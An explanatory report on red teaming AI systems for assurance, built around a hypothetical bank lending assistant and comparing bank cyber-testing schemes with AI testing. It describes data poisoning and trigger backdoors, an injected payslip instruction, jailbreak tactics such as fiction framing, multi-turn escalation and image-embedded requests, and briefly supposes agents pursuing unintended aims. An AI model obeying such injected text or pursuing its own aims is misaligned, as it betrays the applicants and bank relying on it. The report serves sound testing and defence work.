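# Red Teaming AI Models and Data as Independent Assurance

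## What are red teaming and assurance?

Red teaming is the practice of testing a system by acting as its adversary, with the owner's permission. Armed forces developed it to test their war plans, and computer-security specialists later adopted it to test networks. In the 2020s, AI companies, governments and outside researchers began to apply it to machine-learning systems. Much of this newer work is also meant to provide assurance, which is evidence and independent judgement that give a person justified confidence in a stated claim about a system. Customers and regulators rarely get to look inside a model, so they want someone independent to attack it and tell them how far to trust it.

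### A lending assistant

Suppose a bank puts an assistant on its website to handle loan applications. Applicants type questions and upload payslips. The assistant compares the documents with the bank's lending policy, requests a record from a credit agency and recommends to a loan officer whether the bank should lend.

Its central part is a machine-learning model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. A training process adjusts the weights until the program reproduces the patterns in a collection of examples. The model forms something like a rule for handling a plumber with an irregular income by training on past cases. No programmer writes that rule, and engineers mostly cannot work it out afterwards by reading the weights. The system also includes the ordinary software around the model: the upload page, the customer database and the code that contacts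 the credit agency.

Training data is everything the model learns from. For the lending assistant, that means a huge body of general text, sample conversations that show good answers, people's ratings of its drafts, and records of old loans showing who repaid. Grzelak, Olive and Pande point out in *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*, a Google white paper, that a change to training data can have effects as large as a change to the code of an ordinary program. Programmers have long-established ways of reviewing each change to code, but these are hard to apply to a dataset with billions of entries. Deliberately altering data to make a system misbehave is called data poisoning. It can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, the assistant might judge everyone normally until an application contains a certain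 odd phrase, and then recommend approval. Investigators who suspect tampering start with the data's provenance, the record of where it came from and how it changed.

Operational data is what the deployed system reads or stores while it works, including the applicant's messages, the payslip, the policy document it looks up, the credit agency's reply, its memory of earlier conversations, and its logs. Attackers can also use this data. For example, an applicant could add a line to a payslip instructing the assistant to treat the income as verified. If the assistant obeys, the applicant has succeeded with an indirect prompt injection, meaning instructions planted in content that an AI system reads and then follows. A doctored payslip affects only one or a few applications, whereas poisoned training data can affect every applicant until someone retrains the model.

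### Red team, penetration test, benchmark and audit

The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes a *red team* as a group authorised to emulate a potential adversary's attack on an organisation. It aims to improve the organisation's defences by showing what a successful attack would do and which defences work. At the bank, such a team would begin with a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they want, and what access and resources they have. It might describe a fraud ring that has stolen identity papers but no inside help, and wants loans it will never repay. The team and the bank then sign rules of engagement, a written agreement on scope, permitted methods, limits, legal cover and reporting. After that, the team tries what the ring would try, whether the weakness is in the bank's model, the website or the help desk.

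A penetration test is narrower than a red team exercise. A glossary from University at Albany (2019) defines it as security testing in which authorised evaluators mimic real attacks to find ways around the security features of an application, system or network. That definition overlaps with most definitions of a red team, and practitioners do not all distinguish the two in the same way. The usual difference is that penetration testers search a defined technical target, such as the upload page and the database behind it, for exploitable flaws without imitating a particular adversary.

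A benchmark evaluation runs the model through a fixed set of cases with known answers and produces a score. The bank might write 2,000 invented applications, label each with the correct decision and count how often the assistant agrees. This makes two versions of a model easy to compare, but the cases don't adapt to the model's responses the way an attacker does after each failed attempt.

An audit compares a system, and the conduct of the people who run it, with stated criteria such as a law, a standard or the bank's own policy. The auditor asks who approved the training data and whether declined applicants received reasons. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, a survey from Carnegie Mellon University (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), repeats a warning from the older security literature that red teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one may share less about possible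 weaknesses. This is plausible, because an employee who expects a grade has a reason to keep quiet. It is also awkward for outsiders who want assurance from a red team, because they are asking for something close to a grade.

These methods catch different faults. Suppose the assistant checks English payslips carefully but accepts altered ones in Polish. A benchmark made of English cases would miss this. Penetration testers may find nothing wrong with the upload page, and an auditor may well find a rule requiring document checks and a log of the assistant performing them. A red team imitating the fraud ring has a fair chance of finding the fault, since the ring would keep trying until something worked. Now suppose the assistant declines applicants from certain districts slightly more often than their repayment records justify. A red team that files sixty applications will almost certainly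 see nothing unusual. Analysts could find the pattern by applying outcome testing to fifty thousand past decisions. Outcome testing compares what a model predicted or did with what happened or should have happened.

### Claim, evidence and judgement

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), an international vocabulary standard, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". It defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that sets limits on a clearly defined property, and on the uncertainty about it, for a given period and under given conditions. "The lending assistant is safe" does not meet this definition, but the following statement might: "Until the next model update, applicants who can only type messages and upload files will obtain another customer's data in fewer than one in 100,000 conversations."

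In the same vocabulary, evidence is the data that an argument for the claim relies on, and it can come from tests, inspections, simulations or audits. The argument has to explain why that data supports the claim. ISO/IEC/IEEE also borrow the distinction between valid and sound arguments from logic. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. For example, a team might argue that no fraudster can succeed because its testers tried every route open to a fraudster and none worked. That argument is valid but almost certainly unsound, because nobody tries every route.

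The definition does not specify who judges the argument. If only the bank judges it, an outsider has little more than the bank's word to rely on. Assurance that matters to outsiders therefore needs a claim, evidence for it, and someone with no stake in the result to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

Finding a flaw is different from supporting a claim of safety. If the bank claims that no applicant can ever obtain another customer's data, one successful attack refutes it, even if that attack is unusual. But a thousand failed attacks would not prove the claim, since the next attacker may have an idea that nobody on the team had. Grzelak and colleagues note that testing a complex model on a sample of inputs cannot rule out bad behaviour on some other input that an attacker crafts to cause it. Large language models are also harder to test because the same prompt can produce different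 answers. If an attack works once in a hundred tries, a tester who repeats it five times has about a 95 per cent chance of seeing it fail every time.

Testing a claim about a rate requires different evidence, because one leak does not refute "fewer than one in 100,000". Testers need an attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that achieve a defined bad result, and some reason to think that their attempts resemble those of real attackers. Three successes in 400 attempts is a rate of 0.75 per cent, but only for those attempts, since a more skilful team might have succeeded thirty times.

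For these reasons, security departments seldom rely on a red team alone. Google's red team, according to Grzelak and colleagues, works alongside teams that scan for known vulnerabilities, teams that detect and respond to intrusions, and teams that study what real attackers are doing.

### From war games to language models

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the colours red and blue to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Blue pieces stood for Prussia and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. Feffer and colleagues date the military's formal use of the term "red team" to the 1960s.

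Red teaming is older than the term. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, lists early successes and failures in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003). One success was a series of war games at the US Naval War College between 1923 and 1935, which showed that aircraft carriers could operate independently of battleships and changed what the navy bought. One failure was Japan's war-gaming for Pearl Harbor. The raid sank or disabled most of the American battleships, as intended, but the games had tested the plan only within the planners' own assumptions. The planners had never considered how carriers would affect the course of the war, or what would follow if the attackers left the dry docks, workshops and oil stores intact.

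The Defense Science Board used the term broadly. Besides teams that play the enemy, it included devil's advocates and advisory boards, because all of them deliberately challenge the organisation that set them up. One of its examples is close to assurance as this report uses the word. In the early 1970s the US Navy set up a programme to look for weaknesses in American missile submarines that the Soviet Union might exploit. The investigators had access to the details of the submarine programme, were free to criticise it, and reported to a senior official who was outside its line of management and could order corrections.

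Computer security adopted the idea in the 1980s, when, according to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators simulate attacks on classified systems. Similar groups were called "tiger teams", a term aerospace engineers had used in the 1960s for specialists who looked for every possible source of failure in a spacecraft. After the September 2001 attacks, the work expanded beyond technical break-ins to entering buildings and deceiving staff.

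The term "red teaming" became widely known through AI in 2023. That August, at the hacker conference DEF CON, thousands of people tried to make eight large language models misbehave in a competition co-hosted by the White House. In October, a presidential executive order used the term eight times and defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer and colleagues found this definition too vague for regulation because it did not specify which risks a test should cover, who should take part or how to report the results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

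### The dispute over "AI red-teaming"

The DEF CON contestants mostly typed prompts, looking for ones that would get a model past its safeguards, the measures meant to stop misuse or harmful output, such as refusal training or an input filter. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that "AI red-teaming" often means only this, and that some experts think it is closer to software stress testing than to red teaming as the security profession knows it. The narrow meaning also leaves out every system that does not converse, such as a model that scores loan applications, even though attackers can copy such a model or poison its data. CSET argues for a definition that covers these attacks, and cites Google and NVIDIA as companies whose red teams already go beyond prompts.

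Others complain that the term "red teaming" is too vague for a reader to know what happened in an exercise. Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises on models including GPT-4, Claude and Bing Chat. The testers included hand-picked specialists, members of the public and other language models, and only half of the exercises led to published examples of harmful output. They conclude that presenting red teaming as a remedy for every risk "verge[s] on security theater". Majumdar and colleagues want red teaming to start before anyone builds anything, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all.

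There is also disagreement about who should do the work. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI red teaming is a specialised branch of cybersecurity red teaming. It draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cybersecurity red teams. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, and none reported the preparatory stages of a conventional engagement, such as scanning the target. None of the cybersecurity papers reported an attack on an AI component. Published papers are an imperfect guide to what professionals do for private clients, but that is unlikely to account for such a sharp split.

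Sinha and colleagues reject the opposing view, that AI differs in kind from ordinary software and that fitting it into cybersecurity's framework would impose the wrong structure on a young field. Supporters of that view want separate centres for handling reports of AI flaws and separate reward schemes for the people who find them. Sinha and colleagues answer that attackers take the easiest way in, whichever department is responsible for it, and that components which are secure individually can still form an insecure system. This seems right for the lending assistant, since a fraud ring would readily combine a doctored payslip with a badly configured database.

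The other side has a stronger case on repairs. Sinha and colleagues concede that many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, whereas a small code change often fixes a conventional software flaw. This makes coordinated disclosure harder, which is the custom of reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishing it after an agreed time.

The phrase can also mean red teaming *with* AI. *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks* (2025) reviews research in which AI helps plan and automate attacks on computer systems. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, a specification for red teaming AI systems, entered the drafting process in April 2025. Its scope includes definitions and terminology, so it may eventually settle some of these differences in meaning.

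From here on, this report uses "red teaming" in the broad sense, to mean any authorised test in which people act as a realistic adversary would against an AI system, whether they target the model, the software around it, the training data or the operational data. Prompting a chatbot is one method among several. This definition excludes challenges to a business plan, which the Defense Science Board would have included.

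## How does a cybersecurity red team work, and what has AI testing taken from it?

A company that hires a cybersecurity red team usually keeps the report to itself. Large banks in Britain and the European Union cannot always do so, because their supervisors oversee some of the tests and learn the results. These tests are probably the closest computer security has come to using red teams for assurance, so they are a useful standard for judging what AI testing has borrowed.

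### Who orders, performs and supervises a bank's test

The Bank of England launched CBEST, a cybersecurity testing scheme, in 2014 with the Treasury, the Financial Conduct Authority and CREST, an industry body that accredits security testers. Vigilance Security Magazine described it as the first scheme of its kind led by a central bank. ITPro's *Bank of England unveils cyber security framework* quotes Andrew Gracie, an executive director at the Bank, who promised that the tests would give "a direct readout" of how well a firm could withstand attackers.

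The firm under test hires the people who attack it. But according to Open Security Architecture's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Penetration Testing*, CBEST requires accredited providers for both the threat intelligence and the attack. RSM UK's *CBEST and Offensive Security* explains that the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's directorate for market infrastructure and the Financial Conduct Authority have all made CBEST part of how they supervise firms.

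The European Central Bank's counterpart is TIBER-EU, a framework for how authorities, financial firms, intelligence providers and testers should work together on a controlled attack. It is not itself law, as Khalil points out in *TIBER-EU Explained*. The binding rules are in the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) and a more detailed supplementary regulation, which took effect in July 2025 according to TRECCERT's *Threat-Led Penetration Testing (TLPT) Under DORA Is Now in Effect*. The euro area's central banks had already revised TIBER-EU to match by February 2025, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA*.

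DORA requires financial firms selected by authorities to undergo such a test at least every three years. The ECB is the responsible authority for the largest banks in the euro area. In November 2025 it issued a guide adopting TIBER-EU as its method, according to the legal news site Regulation Tomorrow. DORA lets some firms use their own staff as testers if they bring in outsiders for every third test, but the largest banks must always use outsiders.

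Regulators call all this "threat-led penetration testing". The tests are red-team exercises in all but name, since the testers imitate particular adversaries.

### One engagement, from agreement to retest

Suppose the bank with the lending assistant must undergo such a test. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a guide for participating firms, divides the work into initiation, threat intelligence, penetration testing and closure. A European test follows similar steps.

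During initiation, the bank agrees on the scope with its supervisor and hires the two providers. The scope starts with services that other people depend on, such as payments or lending, and then covers the computers behind them. A few managers at the bank know about the test and can stop it. The blue team, the staff who watch for and respond to intruders, does not know, because one purpose of the test is to find out whether they notice anything. The parties write the test's limits into rules of engagement.

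Next, the intelligence provider works out who would want to attack this bank and how they would probably do it. Its analysts study recent attacks on similar lenders. They also collect what an outsider could learn about the bank, such as the names of its payments staff, passwords leaked from other websites, and the supplier that runs its help desk. Gracie described the idea as bringing together the best intelligence from government and elsewhere and fitting it to each firm's business. The result is a small number of scenarios. In one, a criminal group that has bought an employee's password wants to redirect payments. In another, the fraud ring wants to take out loans it doesn't intend to repay.

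The attackers then turn the scenarios into a plan and begin scanning. They send requests to find the bank's internet-facing machines and learn what software they run. A scan might find the assistant's upload page, a remote login for staff and a forgotten test server.

Scanning software can list hundreds of possible faults, most of them of little use to an attacker. The testers therefore analyse the faults by asking which would help the adversary in the scenario. A fault that could slow down the bank's careers page would not help someone who wants to redirect payments, but the forgotten server might matter a great deal if it still accepts staff passwords.

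In the next stage, exploitation, the testers use a weakness to gain access they should not have, which confirms that the suspected weakness can be exploited. This carries some risk because a TIBER-EU test runs on the live systems that serve customers, and a mistake could interrupt payments.

An attacker's first foothold is rarely useful on its own. From the forgotten server, the testers try to reach other accounts and machines, which security professionals call lateral movement, until they reach the scenario's goal. If the goal is control of payments, they show that they could approve a payment but don't send any money. The EU rules require this active part of the test to last at least twelve weeks, so the testers can work slowly and quietly, as a patient criminal would. If they reach the payment system in week five and nobody has raised an alarm, the bank has learned that both its access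 controls and its monitoring failed.

In the closure phase, the testers reconstruct their route and the blue team compares that route with what it saw at the time. TIBER-EU has required purple teaming since 2025, according to Law360's *ECB's TIBER-EU 2.0* (2025). In purple teaming, attackers and defenders work through the attack together, looking for points where the defenders could have noticed or stopped it. The bank then draws up a repair plan, which its supervisor can follow up. Retesting this kind of flaw is fairly simple, because someone only has to try the old route again and see whether the forgotten server still accepts staff passwords.

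At the end of a test under DORA, the authority attests that the bank carried out the test according to the rules, not that the bank is secure. Gracie's phrase "direct readout" overstates what any such test can deliver, because the testers follow a few scenarios for a few months. A commentator quoted by Professional Security calls CBESTs "limited point in time assessments" and wants firms to combine them with automated testing of their own controls.

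The same commentator reports that testers succeeded with 469 tactics across 13 CBESTs, or about 36 in each. Without the number of failed attempts, this figure is not a success rate and cannot show whether one bank is safer than another, but it does suggest that accredited testers seldom fail completely. The UK authorities also publish an annual summary of the weaknesses that recur across firms. According to Intertek's *Threat-Led Cyber Security Testing*, the 2025 edition found that the tests kept uncovering fundamental security flaws. A supervisor who sees many tests can therefore learn which weaknesses are common across banks, which no single bank could learn from its own tests.

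### What AI testers took and what they left

A 2025 report by the Software Engineering Institute, a Carnegie Mellon research centre that works under contract to the US Department of Defense, compared 99 AI papers with 69 cybersecurity papers. *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, a later paper by Sinha and colleagues that shares several authors with the report, compares the two literatures across the usual stages of a red-team engagement. Only the AI papers reported attacks on AI components, but they left out pre-engagement work, scanning, vulnerability analysis and the exploitation of conventional software.

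AI researchers started at the exploitation stage of the bank test and skipped the stages before it. Sinha and colleagues complain in particular that few of them build a realistic threat model. Many researchers who study jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own safety policies, try to raise the attack success rate slightly without considering who would use the attack. A fraud ring, for example, has no reason to make the lending assistant write something offensive. Some researchers also treat a model's forbidden answer as a serious breach even though a web search would have produced the same information.

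Adversa AI's *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming* gives more detail from the Institute's report. It counts ten stages in cybersecurity engagements and six in AI ones, and classes 93 of the 99 AI papers as studies of direct prompt attacks only. About 1 per cent examined the pipelines that supply training data, and 5 per cent examined the databases from which deployed systems retrieve documents. Eight papers reported responsible disclosure of their findings. Adversa AI sells AI security testing, so it has an interest in finding the field inadequate. Its article also gives the share of jailbreaking as 85 per cent in one place, although 93 out of 99 is 94 per cent. The exact figures need caution, but this discrepancy is far too small to explain the neglect of data.

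There is a similar gap in tools. Cybersecurity testers have long had large, maintained tool collections that work together, such as Kali Linux and Metasploit. Sinha and colleagues describe the AI equivalents as mostly leftover research code that focuses on the model and leaves out the software around it. That may be changing, as CSET has since catalogued 18 tools that can run tests directly against a target model and five more that help testers in other ways, such as by generating prompts. But testers still need a threat model, and without one they may simply run whatever tests a tool offers.

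A count of papers is weak evidence about what professionals do. Researchers who publish a new attack have little reason to describe a contract. Often there is none, because they downloaded an open model and attacked it on their own computer, with no owner to negotiate with and no network to scan. Commercial teams may sign a careful agreement and then publish nothing. Selection also partly explains why every AI paper attacked an AI component, since a search for papers on AI red teaming will mostly find papers about attacks on AI. Some of the 69 cybersecurity papers may describe networks that contained no AI, so they cannot show that security teams would not attack a lending assistant if they found one today.

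The count is better evidence about what outsiders can learn. A customer or regulator will find almost nothing in the research literature about how an AI red team chose its adversary or what it agreed with the owner. Only a few accounts of working practice exist, such as Microsoft's lessons from red teaming 100 of its generative AI products. Newcomers also learn the trade partly from published papers, which would teach them a lot about prompts but little about how to decide which ones are worth trying.

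### How an AI target differs

AI testing leaves out some stages of a cybersecurity red team exercise for good reason, because an AI model can respond differently to the same attack. A forgotten server that accepts a stolen password will keep accepting it unless someone changes something, but a lending assistant may follow instructions in a doctored payslip once and ignore the same payslip an hour later.

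According to CSET, contestants at DEF CON's second public generative AI competition, in 2024, had to prove that their input was statistically likely to produce bad output; a single bad answer was not enough. No standard definition of a flaw existed, so the organisers defined one as behaviour that seriously violated the model card, the developer's published description of the model. This made the contest easier to judge, but it also means that a developer who promises less in its model card will appear to have fewer flaws.

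An auditor has the same difficulty as the contest judges. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, warn that an attack success rate applies only to the session that produced it, and that someone repeating the test may not get the same figure. They suggest running the test many times and treating the result as a rough benchmark. They add that a banking chatbot's success rate means little if the prompts have nothing to do with banking, and propose scoring banking prompts separately. Testers rechecking the lending assistant would therefore need to submit the old payslip, and variations on it, often enough to tell a real improvement from luck.

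It is also hard to know why a model failed. Sinha and colleagues observe that common software vulnerabilities tend to come from specific, isolated mistakes, such as a wrongly configured access control. An engineer can find and correct the setting. A model's failure may stem from particular training examples whose effect nobody saw until much later, and looking inside the model seldom reveals the connection. The researchers add that security testers also sometimes face opaque targets, such as programs whose source code the vendor keeps secret. But someone at the vendor can read that code. When the lending assistant follows an instruction in a payslip, even its developer may be unable to explain why or fix it dependably. The bank can train it to reject that payslip and still not know whether the training removed the cause or only taught the model to recognise one wording.

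Sinha and colleagues say that conventional red teams worry mainly about harm to the organisation, such as lost money or reputation, while AI can harm both its users and people who have never used it. Bank tests fit this contrast imperfectly, because the Bank of England justifies CBEST partly by the harm that a cyber-attack could do to consumers and to financial stability. But that harm comes from an attack, whereas the lending assistant could turn down too many applicants from certain districts while working exactly as the bank built it.

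For harms of this sort, Sinha and colleagues advise red teams to bring in other specialists: psychologists when a test concerns users' mental health, and chemists or virologists when it concerns help with weapons. They also want employers to protect testers who spend their days drawing out disturbing material, and to offer them help afterwards. AI systems that act on their own pose a further difficulty because they may pursue aims their developers did not intend, in which case the software itself is the adversary. Security has no exact precedent for this, though Sinha and colleagues see a parallel in the way organisations plan for a disloyal employee.

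### One discipline or two?

Sinha and colleagues nonetheless place AI red teaming within cybersecurity. Companies build AI products with one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software, so they argue that attackers will go for whichever part is weakest. Red teaming is defined by imitating attackers, and a team that tests only the model or only the software does not behave as an attacker would.

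CSET describes a case that supports them. Officials worry that a language model might make an attacker more dangerous. The added danger depends on the attacker's existing skill, how the attacker uses the model, and the network under attack. A red team with access only to the model may learn something about the first two, but nothing about the network.

They also argue that extending cybersecurity's agreed procedures, legal customs and ways of reporting flaws would take less work than inventing new ones. Cybersecurity has already adapted to the internet, cloud computing and connected household devices, each of which looked new at the time. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, similarly classes AI red teaming as one part of software testing and evaluation, a practice more than four decades old. CISA's *AI Red Teaming* urges specialists in AI evaluation to avoid "reinventing the wheel".

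The weakest-link argument is a convincing reason to test the model and the software in a single engagement, but it doesn't follow that one profession has to do all the work. CBEST already divides the job between two disciplines, with an intelligence provider and a separate team of attackers. A third firm could supply people who understand models.

People who want AI to have its own institutions start from the harms it can cause. Gavin Klondike, a panellist quoted in a Cloud Security Alliance article, calls AI red teaming "more holistic than traditional red teaming" because it covers safety and ethics as well as security. The article comes from TrojAI, which sells AI security products and could gain from the distinction. Bajema (2024), who has no such product to sell, thinks in *How Red Teaming Goes Wrong in AI* that the most advanced models demand a range of strategies, and not only "a tool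 recycled from cybersecurity". The report summarised in Digital Government Hub's *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* addresses who should take part, and favours public exercises in which the people exposed to a system's harms help to test it.

These objections rest on the point that cybersecurity's methods assume an owner with something to protect and an attacker who wants it. When a distressed person confides in a chatbot and gets bad advice, there is no attacker for a red team to imitate. Sinha and colleagues would reply that a security team can widen its list of risks and consult the right experts. In their view, the vulnerabilities are not different in kind, even if the systems are, and good controls can make a secure system out of insecure components.

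This reply works better for methods than for goals. In their own list of responsibilities, Sinha and colleagues tell red teams to put the host organisation's goals first. That makes sense when the host is the likely victim, but much less when the victims are loan applicants, whose interests the bank may not share. Bank testing partly addresses this by involving a financial supervisor alongside the host, with some say over the scope and access to the result. This arrangement, which owes more to financial regulation than to hacking, would probably help outsiders more than anything else AI testing might take from cybersecurity.

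Researchers once found a way to make a language model reveal parts of its training data. They told OpenAI, which fixed the flaw, but Google later released models that still had it. Sinha and colleagues blame poor coordination and want AI companies to adopt cybersecurity's customs for disclosing flaws. Supporters of separate AI centres could answer that those customs already existed and the warning still did not reach Google.

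Majumdar and colleagues want AI testers to learn from cybersecurity's experience of testing and reporting, but they also think cybersecurity narrowed red teaming by treating it purely as a contest to break things. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* they instead describe red teaming as a joint inquiry into what an organisation did, or failed to do, that could lead to failure in real conditions. They propose red teaming at two levels. At the model level, testers look for the limits of what the model can do and for risks that belong to the model itself. At the system level, they examine the whole project through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement.

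For the lending assistant, the team would examine the old loan records before anyone trained on them, since past lending may have been unfair. During maintenance, it would check whether the assistant's judgement had got worse as the economy changed, and at retirement it would check what had happened to the stored payslips. A weakness found in the model would prompt a fresh look at the system around it, and vice versa. This covers much more than the 99 papers did. It also stretches the term "red teaming", because several of these tasks are ordinary good management and need no adversary.

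Majumdar and colleagues also acknowledge that cybersecurity practices may not work on systems whose behaviour is probabilistic and whose effects depend on how people use them. This doubt applies equally to Sinha and colleagues. The earlier stages of an engagement should carry over fairly well, because a bank can agree a scope and study who might attack it whatever software it runs. The doubt is more serious for exploitation and retesting, where the testers have to deal with the model itself.

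## How do testers attack a model?

AI companies keep some of their testing methods private, as Feffer and colleagues noted, but two have given fairly detailed accounts. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI has recruited outsiders to test its models since 2022. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) covers Microsoft's own red team, which had carried out more than 80 operations by October 2024. The models in both papers are now out of date, but anyone planning a campaign today faces the same decisions.

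### A campaign from start to finish

Suppose the bank asks an outside team to attack the model in its lending assistant. The team first has to choose which harms to look for. OpenAI's planners try to pair each area of testing with the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" For the bank, one answer would be that a stranger learns a customer's income by typing questions into the chat. Another would be that a fraud ring gets a loan. Microsoft's team also starts from the harm and works backwards to the ways an adversary could cause it. In its experience, testers who start from an attack technique are less likely to find anything that matters in practice.

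Testers narrow their choice of attacks according to what the model can do. Some large models can read instructions written in a simple code, which may let a forbidden request get past the safeguards. Bullwinkel and colleagues would skip that test on a small model that can't read the code. They also found that the larger models in Microsoft's Phi-3 series were generally better at following instructions, which makes a model more useful but may also make it easier to manipulate.

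Testers can also imitate ordinary users who run into a failure by accident. Microsoft's team, for example, plays a bereaved person who asks a chatbot for advice. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it than when someone has worked to get it. The bank should include ordinary users in its test, since most of its applicants are honest.

The testers a team needs depend on the harms it is looking for. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized natural science, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act on its own and seek power. For DALL-E 3, which makes pictures, it was more concerned with misinformation and bias. OpenAI's staff choose the initial areas because they have seen the early results, and the outside testers then refine or widen the selection. The bank would want a tester who has investigated loan fraud and at least one who can read a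 payslip in Polish.

The team and the bank must also agree on which version to attack. Ahmad and colleagues describe four options: an early model with no safeguards, a model that refuses some requests, a nearly finished system with further protection around the model, or the product that customers use. Testing an early model can show developers what it might do without protection, but the model is awkward to use and the public will never use it. The finished product includes everything that protects the public, such as monitoring and enforcement of the rules, but by then any flaw has already reached customers.

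The bank's testers can switch off the upload filter to learn whether the model itself resists a doctored payslip, or leave it on to learn whether a real applicant could succeed with one. The two tests may give very different attack success rates, so a rate means little unless the report also gives the version and settings.

Testers can reach the model through a direct connection, which lets them use a program to send thousands of prompts, or through the ordinary chat page, which is slower but closer to what applicants experience. When OpenAI is looking for unknown risks, it often gives testers broad instructions and lets them decide how to proceed. For more structured work, it may set the topics, the threat models and the format for reporting findings.

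Some testers disguise a forbidden request, for example by presenting it as fiction. Others work toward it gradually over a conversation. Cisco, which sells AI security products, found that single prompts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 2.19 per cent of attempts, while longer conversations succeeded in 11.16 per cent. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 2.74 and 24.68 per cent. Testers can also put the request in a picture. Microsoft's team found that a model that accepts both text and pictures usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activity, but often complied when the instructions appeared inside a picture.

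Some researchers calculate attacks instead of writing them, using the model's internal numbers to search for an input that pushes it towards a chosen answer. This takes a lot of computing and typically requires full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't allow. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often work as well, and sometimes better. They cite a study of 100 web pages that appeared to have fooled a detector of phishing sites, the fake pages that criminals use to steal passwords. The makers of those pages had relied on simple tricks such as cropping an image or stretching a logo.

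Other attacks use indirect prompt injection or exploit a flaw in the ordinary software around the model. Microsoft's team found an AI video service with an outdated component that could have let an attacker use a malicious video file to access internal resources. The developers fixed the flaw without changing the model, by updating the component and isolating it from the network.

The testers record each prompt and answer, the type of harm, and how serious they think it is and why. Someone must then decide whether the answer was a failure. If the lending assistant tells an applicant which document would most improve her chances, it may be giving good service or revealing the bank's lending rules. At OpenAI, staff check whether an existing policy covers the example and whether the answer broke it. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave.

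The developer therefore makes the final decision on what counts as a failure, which is a serious weakness if outsiders are to rely on the result. Ahmad and colleagues partly concede this when they say that red teaming needs thresholds set from outside and ways of holding people accountable for the risks it uncovers.

Microsoft uses language models to mark some of the answers. They do well with obvious material such as hate speech but are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where the team has had to ask specialists. Other failures show up only across many answers. To test a picture generator for gender bias, the team described people such as a secretary and a boss without giving their gender, requested 50 pictures per description and labelled the people by hand.

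After a campaign, the developer may publish some findings in a system card, a document about a model's tests and risks. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose which versions the testers had and when, what they looked for, their backgrounds, and a few examples that affected decisions. Developers have reason to withhold some details, because a newly discovered jailbreak could help criminals before anyone has fixed it.

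Developers then fix what they can and test again. OpenAI has also turned testers' discoveries into repeatable tests. For DALL-E 3, it took prompts that testers had written, used GPT-4 to produce more like them, and had a GPT-4 classifier check whether the system refused or adequately rewrote each bad request. Such tests take little effort to run after every update, which is useful because developers often change a model after release and the original findings may then no longer apply.

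### Experts, crowds and automated attackers

Invited experts are good at finding harms that nobody has yet thought to measure. Testers of GPT-4o, a model that can hold a spoken conversation, found that it sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice. OpenAI then built safeguards and a test for this fault. Scientists also helped the company judge how well its o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments, a judgment that laypeople could not have made.

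But experts are expensive, and a small group knows only some languages and trades. Microsoft's team tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. Although the later stage of training used only English, the models' refusals carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. The team doesn't assume this holds for languages with less text to train on, and it expects ideas of harm to differ between cultures.

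Ahmad and colleagues add that experts who see a model early may gain an unfair advantage in their own research or business. Judging answers also becomes harder as models improve, because the tester must know enough to recognise a dangerous answer.

Opening the testing to a crowd brings in more people and a wider range of ideas. The contest at DEF CON in August 2023 used 156 computers, according to Foreign Policy's *Inside the White House-Backed Effort to Hack AI* (2023). Each contestant had 50 minutes to make models from eight companies perform harmful tasks, such as claiming to be human, spreading misinformation or repeating stereotypes. Each success earned 20 to 50 points. The organisers named the models after chemical elements so that contestants would not know which company's model they were attacking.

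They hosted 2,200 sessions over two and a half days, including some for people who had queued again. The winner completed 21 challenges. One contestant asked a model how to watch someone secretly. It refused several versions of her request, but another company's model complied with the last one almost at once. Foreign Policy notes that companies usually keep such exercises secret, so the event gave the public a rare look at one. It was less useful for measurement, because the 50-minute sessions left little time to develop a difficult attack and contestants had a reason to go after easy points.

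A much larger contest ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Gray Swan, a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, held it with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The targets were agents, AI systems that can take actions such as opening files or making payments. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts against 22 anonymous models, of which about 62,000 succeeded. Contestants tried to trigger 44 harmful behaviours and shared $171,800 in prizes. A secondary account, Antares's *Actual Status of AI Agents' Safety*, reports nearly 2,000 participants.

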